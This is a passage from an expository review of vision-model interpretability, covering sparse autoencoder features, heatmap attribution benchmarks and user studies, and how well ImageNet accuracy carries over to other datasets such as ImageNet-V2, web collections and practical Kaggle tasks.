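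*IRIS* (2026) trains autoencoders on just 256 Imagenette images to study how transformers respond to the orientation of lines. The test images were striped patterns, but the autoencoders learned from natural photographs so that their features would match what the networks normally process. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) adds a test on ten ImageNet dog breeds, out of concern that Imagenette was too easy. Some of the resulting features picked out dogs of the same breed with their heads in the same position. Features this specific are unlikely to appear with Imagenette, which has only one dog breed.

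### Do the features change with the images?

No published study appears to have trained autoencoders on the same vision network with different image collections and compared the features. The closest evidence comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which trained autoencoders on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and tested them on other images without retraining. The study fitted one simple classifier to the sparse features and another to the network's original features, both with ImageNet's classes.

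| Test images | DINOv2 accuracy (%) | With sparse features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | 75.2 | 66.3 |

The sparse features improved results on most of these sets but lowered them by almost nine points on paintings, cartoons and sculptures. An autoencoder trained on photographs may discard information needed for artistic images, but the gain on sketches doesn't fit that explanation well. CLIP's sparse features also did about two points worse than its original ones on the artistic images. With a ResNet trained only on ImageNet, the sparse features did worse on every set. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's own features, which they describe as highly specific to ImageNet,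 so the problem there may lie in the network rather than the autoencoder.

Olson and colleagues also looked for features that match broader groups in WordNet. In one late layer of DINOv2, they found 90 features that each responded to all the ImageNet classes in a group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, and to no others. As with Broden, the available labels limited what they could find. The method could find only groups made of ImageNet classes, so it could not have identified a feature for children or hospital equipment.

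An experiment that changed the autoencoder's images would need a control, because autoencoders can differ even when they learn from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and those with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them between runs. If an autoencoder trained on ImageNet shared 30% of its features with one trained on Places, the difference would be no larger than the one Paulo and Belrose found without changing the data.

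The autoencoder's design also matters. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues trained several designs on the same handwritten digits. The basic design described above learned features that looked like whole digits, while the others learned pen strokes.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights find features with similar effects on a vision network's output. The autoencoders were trained on 4,000 COCO photographs. Li paired the most similar features from different runs, removed each in turn from the vision network's activity, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features.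 The same comparison could test the effect of the images by checking whether fewer pairs pass when the two autoencoders are trained on different collections.

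## Heatmap explanations on ImageNet and on other images

Researchers compare heatmap methods by scoring their maps on hundreds or thousands of pictures, often from ImageNet, so a method may score well partly because of which pictures they used.

The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the score for the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad measures how much it varies between those copies. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Grad-CAM combines the maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its influence on the class score. These maps are often only 7 by 7 squares, so Grad-CAM enlarges the result to fit the picture, which produces soft blobs. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP hide parts of the picture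 and record how the score changes.

Different methods give different maps for the same prediction. There is no correct map to check them against, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

### Hiding the important pixels

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the pixels it marks as most important should quickly lower the network's score for its predicted class. This test is called deletion. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define it as

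D = (1/L) Σ s(k), with k running from 1 to L,

where s(k) is the class score without the k most important pixels, and L is the largest number of pixels hidden. A low D is good. Suppose a network gives "whippet" a score of 10, and hiding the marked pixels in three equal steps lowers this to 6, 3 and 0, for an average of 3. If hiding random pixels lowers it only to 9, 8 and 7, for an average of 8, the heatmap has found pixels that matter.

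Gevaert and colleagues hid at most 15% of the pixels, because a picture looks less like the training images as more of it is hidden. A related test, insertion, starts with a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

Hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, and every choice has drawbacks. Using the dataset's average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to average. Random noise adds sharp contrasts that were absent from the network's training images, while blurring may leave the information in place. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with different replacements agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, the correlation between scores computed with average colour and with noise was only 0.54.

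Some researchers retrain the network on pictures with the important pixels missing, so that the gaps are familiar. Gevaert and colleagues reject this because the retrained network may use other parts of the picture. The test then shows where the data contain useful information rather than what the original network used.

Deletion and insertion can also contradict each other. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, scored six methods on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders:

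| Method | Rank by deletion | Rank by insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient multiplied by the picture | 3 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 |

Grad-CAM did worse than a random map on deletion but was the only method to beat one on insertion. The team took Grad-CAM from the network's first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one, so its two ranks are weak evidence of how the method normally performs. However, integrated gradients also changed rank, from first on deletion to last on insertion.

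Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels, which the network never learned to interpret. The coarseness of the maps may also matter. Gevaert's team found that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which mark whole regions, did well on some scores, while methods that mark scattered pixels did well on others. Removing scattered pixels might disrupt a network even if those pixels were unimportant, but keeping only scattered pixels on a blank background leaves little that the network can recognize.

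### Overlap with the object

Another way to score a heatmap is to compare it with an outline people have drawn around the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet's pictures. They tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, although not every method works on every network.

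One of their scores, the pointing game, counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside a rectangular box around the object. Another measures the share of the heat that falls inside the exact outline:

E = (sum of h(i) over pixels inside the outline) / (sum of h(i) over all pixels),

where h(i) is the heat at pixel i. A map with the same heat everywhere would score the share of the picture that the object covers. In these pictures the average is 18%, so a random map scores about 0.18. The boxes are much larger, covering 59% of the picture on average, and a random map wins the pointing game about 60% of the time.

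ImageNet's objects also tend to be near the centre. A map with one compact bright spot in the middle will therefore win the pointing game on most pictures, whatever the network used. The exact outlines are much harder to match:

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
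| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM had a perfect box score on three networks, but 40% to 49% of its heat on those networks fell outside the object. When heatmaps were scored by object outlines instead, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. This change is due entirely to the scoring, because both scores used the same heatmaps and networks.

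Raw overlap scores from ImageNet and from medical scans can't be compared directly, because they depend on the size of the target. If a lesion covers 2% of a scan, a random map scores about 0.02, compared with 0.18 on ImageNet. On a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, such a lesion covers about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one square in Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 grid. If the lesion lies across the corner where four squares meet, a map that lights up exactly those four squares scores only about 0.25. That is about 12 times the random score for the scan, whereas the 0.58 on ImageNet is only about three times the random score there.

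The coarse grid is still a drawback for small targets. The four squares cover about 8% of the scan, so a doctor would see a bright area four times the size of the lesion. In an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a dog, an area that size would fit inside the dog.

### The same pictures with different networks

Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 pictures throughout, so differences in the pictures can't be why methods did well on some networks and badly on others. They ranked the methods by pointing game score for each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a recent transformer, it was only 0.17.

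Some of this disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences determined their order. But Grad-CAM's drop on EfficientViT-B2, where it scored below a random map, is too large to dismiss as noise.

Grad-CAM relies on each position in a network's last feature map mostly reflecting the same position in the image, but EfficientViT mixes information from the whole image into every position. Nishankar's team found that EfficientViT's last map was much more uniform than that of Swin-B, another transformer, and that Grad-CAM's bright spots often landed away from the object.

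The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size. The experiment is relevant to ImageNet mainly because it shows that rankings can change a great deal even when the pictures stay the same. A change in ranking between two datasets can therefore be attributed to the pictures only if the networks are the same.

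The benchmark also shows that some faithfulness scores measure little. One of them, faithfulness correlation, is the correlation between how important the heatmap rated a set of pixels and how much the network's score drops when those pixels are hidden. The team hid 224 pixels at a time and repeated this 20 times per picture. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

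Too few repetitions may be part of the problem. A correlation calculated from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The scores for single pictures had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce. Hiding 224 pixels also removes less than half a percent of the picture, which may be too little to affect the network's answer. Using more repetitions or hiding more pixels might give clearer results.

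### Eight image collections

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain greyscale pictures 28 pixels wide. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN contain colour pictures 32 pixels wide. The other three, ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places365, contain photographs that the team used at 224 pixels wide.

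The clearest change in ranking involved DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's responses to a picture and to a reference, such as a blank picture. DeepSHAP averages the result over many references, which takes far more computation but has a stronger theoretical justification. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the pictures by most scores. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly even, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most pictures by almost every score.

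These percentages measure how often one method beats the other, not by how much. The two methods' overall scores were very similar on all the datasets, so DeepSHAP's advantage on ImageNet was frequent but small. Someone who chose DeepSHAP because of its ImageNet results would need much more computation and might get slightly worse maps on images like those in MNIST.

The cause of the reversal is unclear because the team used a different network for each dataset. They used a network with two convolutional layers for MNIST, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The datasets also differ in picture size, subject and number of classes.

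The three collections of larger photographs make a fairer comparison because the team used a ResNet-18 for all of them. Results differed less among these three than among the datasets of small colour pictures. On all three, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some scores, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a relative of integrated gradients did well on others. Places365's classes are very different from ImageNet's, so the similar results suggest that findings about heatmap methods on ImageNet may hold reasonably well for other everyday photographs of the same size, at least for scores based on hiding pixels.

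Even within one dataset, the best method varied from picture to picture. Gevaert's team measured how consistent the rankings were with

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Most scores had fairly low values. A method's place in a benchmark is therefore an average over pictures that often disagree, and a dataset with a different mix of pictures could change it.

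The team recommends retesting methods for each new use, and demonstrated the procedure on ImageNet. After they dropped every score with α below 0.3, no method was best on all the remaining scores. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of them but clearly lost on two, one based on hiding whole segments of the image and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes.

### A method tuned on ImageNet outlines

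Many heatmap methods have adjustable settings, and tuning them on ImageNet could make a method look better there than on other images. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests for this effect in a new family of methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for the predicted class and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the inputs that contributed to it. The new methods add settings for things such as how strongly the score is concentrated on the most important paths.

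The researchers chose the settings using 50 pictures from ImageNet-S and tested them on 565 others. The network was ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The best version scored 0.711 on a measure of how much of the heat lies on the object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method.

They then tested the new method on 2,743 examples from Pascal VOC, with the same network and settings. They retuned the existing methods on Pascal pictures, which gave those methods an advantage. The new method still scored higher for overlap with objects, 0.459 to 0.413, so its lead wasn't limited to the ImageNet pictures used for tuning.

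Its other results were weaker. A version that averages over many altered copies of the picture had the best ImageNet-S result on another overlap score, which uses only the hottest pixels. Its lead over KernelSHAP was not statistically significant (0.836 against 0.823), and other methods came first on Pascal. The new methods did not lead the pointing game or the faithfulness tests on either dataset.

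The order of the older methods changed too. TIBAV, a transformer method, scored 0.615 on ImageNet-S, behind two versions of LRP at 0.644, but was the best of the older methods on Pascal. This change is easier to interpret than those in Gevaert's comparison because the network stayed the same, although the new settings may have contributed to it. Smaller objects would lower every method's score, so the lower scores on Pascal do not show that the maps got worse.

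The new method, which was tuned for overlap, was also less faithful to the network than the best method on that measure. When the researchers hid up to 20% of the pixels, its maps scored 7.48, compared with 6.43 for the most faithful method, and lower is better. Concentrating the heat on a few paths made the maps fit the objects more closely, but it may also have removed evidence that the network used outside the objects' outlines. Researchers who choose methods by their overlap with ImageNet's objects may therefore get neat maps that are less faithful.

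The pointing game was also flawed in a way that favored KernelSHAP, which came first on ImageNet-S with 0.961. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a patch the same value, and the game counted a hit if any pixel of the hottest patch lay on the object. When the researchers instead drew one random pixel from that patch, KernelSHAP fell behind the version that averages over altered copies.

### Huskies, leaves and ImageNet

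None of these scores measures whether heatmaps help people understand a network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then had to predict the network's answers for new pictures without heatmaps, so they needed to have learned something general about how the network worked.

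The team measured the benefit as

utility = (accuracy after training with heatmaps) / (accuracy after training without them),

combined over three rounds of training and testing. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. One control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, which had nothing to do with the network. Each group had 30 people.

Each of the three tasks had two possible answers. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a network that classified leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the network had misclassified, and the heatmaps were supposed to help people understand its mistakes.

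| Heatmaps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the picture | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was very useful on images of huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with it predicted the network's answers 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. On ImageNet, the figures were 54.1% with Grad-CAM and 58.8% without heatmaps, and no method had a utility above 1.00.

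The methods' ranking also almost reversed between the husky task and ImageNet. Grad-CAM went from first to last, and the plain gradient went from joint last to first. Each group had only 30 people, so the small differences on ImageNet may be due to chance. Still, they give no reason to expect that the best method for finding a background bias will also be best for understanding ImageNet errors.

Heatmaps show where the important pixels are, but not which of their features the network used. For the husky network, the location is enough, because a person who sees the heat on the snow can guess that snow leads to one answer and grass to the other. For two similar ImageNet classes, the heat may fall on the same place. A bright spot over a terrier's head doesn't show whether the network used the ears, the muzzle or the texture of the fur.

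Colin and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A heatmap's complexity, and how hard it was to tell which feature it pointed to, predicted failures better than standard faithfulness scores did. Those scores did not predict at all which methods would help people.

However, the tasks differed in more than their pictures. The husky network had one simple bias that explained most of its behaviour, while the ImageNet network's mistakes could have had many causes. Heatmaps might be just as helpful with ImageNet photographs if the network relied on an equally simple background cue. The result is therefore better evidence about how well heatmaps explain complicated decisions than about how well they work on ImageNet's pictures.

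The husky network also shows a weakness of overlap scores. A faithful heatmap for this network would mark the snow, so it would score badly against an outline of the animal, while a misleading heatmap that marked the animal would score well. The same could happen with an ImageNet network that recognizes a tench partly by the hands holding it.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied people who classified pictures with the help of a network. The pictures came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, and some were altered to fool the network. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. On the dog breeds, people who had heatmaps and the network's help did worse than the network alone. As in Colin's study, automatic scores were a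 poor guide to how much a heatmap helped people.

The result on dogs fits the idea that location isn't enough for fine distinctions. But comparing the team with the network alone doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because people who know few breeds might overrule the network's correct answers even without seeing a heatmap.

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers two possible reasons for the disappointing results with users. The first is that networks use different strategies from people, so even a good heatmap is hard to understand. When he trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give correct answers, their strategies became more human-like and their accuracy improved. The second reason is that heatmaps leave out too much, which led him to concept explanations, although those can depend heavily on the probe images. Both could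 be true. A network might use an unfamiliar texture on a dog's head, and a heatmap would not show that it was using a texture.

### Medical images

Nielsen and colleagues tested the same six methods on small pictures of colon tissue, skin and blood cells as well as on CIFAR-10. Because deletion and insertion had contradicted each other, they proposed a new score that doesn't replace any pixels. It adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the picture several times:

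new picture = old picture + 0.1 × heatmap.

A heatmap counts as faithful if the network's accuracy falls quickly. The team tested an ordinary ResNet-18, one trained on noisy pictures, and a network that tracks the uncertainty of its weights. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did better than random noise, on both everyday and medical pictures.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test that changes the picture slightly in the direction of the heatmap will favour the gradient on any kind of image. The gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change to the picture most affects the network's output. Nielsen's team expected the gradient to do well because it comes directly from the unmodified network, but the result may reflect how the score is calculated more than how well the method explains a diagnosis.

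Networks trained to withstand noise often produce heatmaps that look more sensible to people, but the study found no consistent sign that these heatmaps were more faithful. A doctor could therefore find such a map convincing without good reason.

Medical images also make it harder to decide what a missing pixel should look like. Integrated gradients gives pixel i a value of

heat(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × (average gradient at i between b and x),

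where x is the picture and b is the blank picture, or baseline. If a pixel has the same value in both, the first factor is zero and the pixel gets no heat, however much the network relies on it.

Black is a common baseline, but dark areas in an X-ray can be a sign of disease. Air looks dark, and a collapsed lung can leave a pocket of air in the chest. With a black baseline, the darkest part of that pocket will get almost no heat, even if it led to the network's diagnosis. The heatmap would then wrongly suggest that the network had missed the disease.

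The same problem affects deletion. A black patch can make healthy tissue look like air, and an average-grey patch can make a dark lung look denser. The network's score might then change because the patch looks like a sign of disease rather than because important information is missing. A grey patch on a photograph of a whippet is also unnatural, but it is less likely to look like evidence for a particular class.

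How much this matters in practice depends on the network and the disease, so it can't be determined from the formula alone. Blurring avoids large black or grey patches but may leave a large lesion visible. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages over many training pictures instead of using one blank baseline. For scans, a researcher could use pictures of healthy patients, so the heatmap would show how a scan differs from a healthy one. Gevaert and colleagues advise choosing a replacement that suits the dataset before comparing methods, and one chosen for ImageNet may not suit scans.

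### Tests with a known answer

When a heatmap for a scan misses a lesion, the heatmap method may have failed, or the network may have used something else, such as a mark on the film. The overlap score is low in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers need images for which they know what caused the network's answer.

One way to test a heatmap is to add an adversarial patch to the image, a small pattern designed to change the network's prediction. If the prediction changes, the patch caused it, and a good heatmap should mark the patch. Gevaert's team measured how well the hottest pixels matched the patch on ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places365. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did significantly better than the other methods on all three. This score also ranked the methods more consistently from image to image than any other score in the study. However, a patch is a compact block, which suits methods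 that mark whole regions. The test is less informative about thin or scattered features, such as a hairline fracture or the texture of fur.

In 2019, Yang and Kim pasted objects from one image collection into scenes from another, so that they could train one network to name the object and another to name the scene using the same pictures. A faithful heatmap method should mark the object much less for the scene network. This partly establishes what a correct heatmap should show for each network, but only for artificial pictures.

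A further test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether its heatmaps change. In *Playing the Network Backward*, maps from a standard version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals once every layer of ViT-B/16 was random. For VGG-16, maps from another LRP method had a correlation of 0.341. These networks had lost everything they had learned from ImageNet, so the remaining similarity must have come from the picture, the network's design and the heatmap method.

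## Whether ImageNet results carry over to other datasets

An ImageNet result can carry over in three senses. A network may keep its accuracy on other pictures, the better of two networks may remain the better one, or the weights learned on ImageNet may help with another task. Any of these can hold when the others fail. Suppose three networks trained on ImageNet also classify new photographs of the same classes, with these invented scores:

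| Network | ImageNet validation set (%) | New photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 76 |
| B | 76 | 64 |
| C | 64 | 50 |

Accuracy falls by 10 to 14 points, so network A should not be expected to reach 86% on other photographs. The ranking stays the same, so choosing A for its ImageNet score was still the right choice. The table does not show whether A's weights would help with another task, such as grading X-rays. To measure that, a researcher would train two copies of A on the X-rays, one starting from the ImageNet weights and one from random weights. The two copies might end up equally accurate even if A is the best design available.

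### A rebuilt test set

By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing networks on the same ImageNet validation pictures and adjusting designs and settings to raise the score, so the scores might have reflected those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by repeating the original collection process to get new pictures and testing existing networks on them.

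The team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers then selected the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48, following instructions modelled on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained a few pictures from the old validation set, so the team could estimate how often workers selected those. The team then chose ten new pictures per class with similar selection rates and removed wrong labels by hand.

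Every network did worse on the new test set:

| Network | Original validation set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third, while ResNet-152 and AlexNet kept exactly the places they had before. A straight line describes the results well:

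new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A network that scores 60% on the original set should score about 46.4% on the new one, and a network that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to about 22.

### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let L be a network's error, S the old test set and S′ the new one. Let D and D′ be the endless supplies of pictures that the old and new collection processes would produce. Then

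L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracketed term is adaptivity, the effect of years of tuning models on the old pictures. The second is a difference between the distributions the two sets of pictures were drawn from. The third is chance, which could explain about one point with 10,000 test pictures.

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If adaptivity were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they followed the longest series of adjustments. Recht and colleagues therefore think a difference between the pictures is the more likely cause, although they acknowledge that tuning could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

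They also built two other test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, and the results depended heavily on which pictures were chosen. Workers had accepted the pictures in the main version 73% of the time on average, and networks lost 11.8 points of accuracy on it. Networks lost only 3.2 points on a version with 85% acceptance and gained 2.1 on one with 93%. This range of about 14 points is as large as the gap in accuracy across nearly all the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

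Workers accepted the original validation pictures 71% of the time, slightly less often than the pictures in the main new version, so acceptance rates don't explain why the new pictures were harder.

The matching itself may be partly responsible, because ten votes are only a rough measure of how recognizable a picture is. A harder picture, which 60% of all workers would accept, has a 21.5% chance of getting exactly seven votes out of ten. An easier one, which 80% would accept, has a 20.1% chance. Seven votes therefore barely distinguish the two kinds, and most pictures with seven votes will be of whichever kind is more common. If harder pictures are twice as common as easier ones among fresh search results, they will make up 68% of those with seven votes. Workers had already filtered the old validation set once, so easier pictures might be twice as common there, and harder ones would make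 up only 35% of those with seven votes.

Matching pictures by votes would then unintentionally produce a harder test set. The proportions are invented, but some effect of this kind will occur whenever fresh search results contain more hard pictures than the old set does. Part of the networks' drop in accuracy would then come from the new set being an imperfect copy of ImageNet.

### Why the ranking can survive

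Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a ranking can survive a drop in accuracy, with the warning that it may not be the true explanation. Give each picture a difficulty t and each network a skill s, and let the network classify the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

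Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Because Φ is an increasing function, a network with more skill gets a higher accuracy on any test set. The invented scores at the start of this section come from this formula, with skills of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the three networks, σ² = 1, and a mean difficulty that rises from 0 to 0.5. The best network loses the least accuracy, as in the real results.

In the model, the same kind of skill applies to every picture. But if one network were better at surface textures and another at outlines, their ranking could reverse on a test set of sketches.

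### Twelve collections from the web

The rebuilt test set had new pictures of the same classes, but people who use an ImageNet network usually have their own classes. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%.

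The team used each network in three ways. It froze the ImageNet features and trained a simple classifier on them, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same design from random weights. It then correlated ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on the new tasks, after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) so that easy and hard datasets could be averaged.

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
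|---|---|
| Frozen ImageNet features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned from ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| Trained from random weights | 0.55 |

These correlations use each network's average over the 12 datasets, which smooths out its strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, so the correlation for a single task is likely to be weaker. When networks were trained from random starting weights, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but 0.29, which was not statistically significant, on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images.

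The figure for frozen features also depends on a condition that public networks don't meet. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used networks as other people had published them, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four common training choices:

- label smoothing, which asks the network to leave a little probability for the wrong classes
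- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- an auxiliary classifier, an extra output partway through the network that also has to name the class
- leaving out an adjustable scale in batch normalization

Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and some raised it. But they harmed the frozen features about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm.

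Kornblith's later work on training losses found a similar conflict, in which stronger separation of ImageNet's classes was associated with worse features for other tasks. This matters for explanation research because two networks can have quite different features despite nearly identical ImageNet scores.

### Six tasks with a practical purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) pointed out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that all 12 of these datasets come from the web. Their subjects vary, from birds to cars to plates of food, but people had posted all the photographs for their own reasons, and researchers had collected them later, often by keyword search. Fang and colleagues instead chose six sets of images that scientists, doctors or companies had gathered to classify.

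The researchers looked for tasks on which other people had already done well, because a lack of improvement is informative only if some other approach does improve the result. On a very easy task such as MNIST, a mediocre ImageNet network already gets 99% right, so a better one has little room to show its advantage. Four of the tasks came from Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions whose leaderboards show what other teams achieved.

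The team fine-tuned 19 networks, including three transformers, on each task. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 83% for recent designs. The team tuned the training settings separately for each network. Over the full range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the new tasks, but the trend was much less certain above 70%. The table gives the results for networks above 70%, with every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

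| Task | Training pictures | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras (15 classes) | 14,071 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Severity of eye disease in retinal photographs (5 grades) | 2,930 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Proteins in microscope images (28 classes) | 22,582 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin (yes or no) | 46,372 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
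| Diseases of cassava leaves (5 classes) | 17,118 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Land use in satellite images (10 classes) | 21,600 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

Networks that did better on ImageNet therefore brought little or no gain on four of the six tasks, all except wildlife and proteins. Some gain on wildlife is no surprise, since ImageNet has many animal classes, but the protein images look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. The leaf images look like something from ImageNet, yet the gain on them was close to zero. How much a dataset looks like ImageNet to a person seems to be a poor guide to whether ImageNet gains carry over to it.

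### Other reasons for the missing gains

The satellite task is weak evidence because the networks nearly solved it. Every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% of the satellite images right, and most got more than 99%.

Scores on the retinal task still had room to improve, and better training raised them, but a network design that is more accurate on ImageNet did not. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the doctors' grades and penalizes large mistakes more than small ones. Stronger changes to the colours and geometry of the training pictures raised it by 0.03. With larger input pictures and extra training photographs as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 on Kaggle's hidden test set, and the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The winning entry combined several networks and scored 0.936, and one of those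 networks scored 0.927 by itself.

Competitors on the cassava task also found that the choice of network made little difference. The winner reported 89.5% accuracy for EfficientNet, 89.4% for the much smaller MobileNet and 88.8% for a transformer, but 91.3% for a combination of networks.

The melanoma result depends on the measure. The table uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network gives a malignant picture a higher score than a benign one. Fang and colleagues found a stronger relation with ImageNet when they used accuracy instead. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 8.8% of the pictures show melanoma, so a program that always answers "benign" would be 91.2% accurate.

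Chance is another possible explanation, because there are so few networks. A correlation among 19 points has to exceed about 0.46 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and none of the six does. Even the two apparent exceptions are therefore uncertain, and a modest real relation on the other tasks could have gone undetected.

Still, some networks are consistently better at practical tasks for reasons that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. Fang and colleagues tried to predict each network's score on one task from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other practical tasks. The average added significant information on every task except the satellite images.

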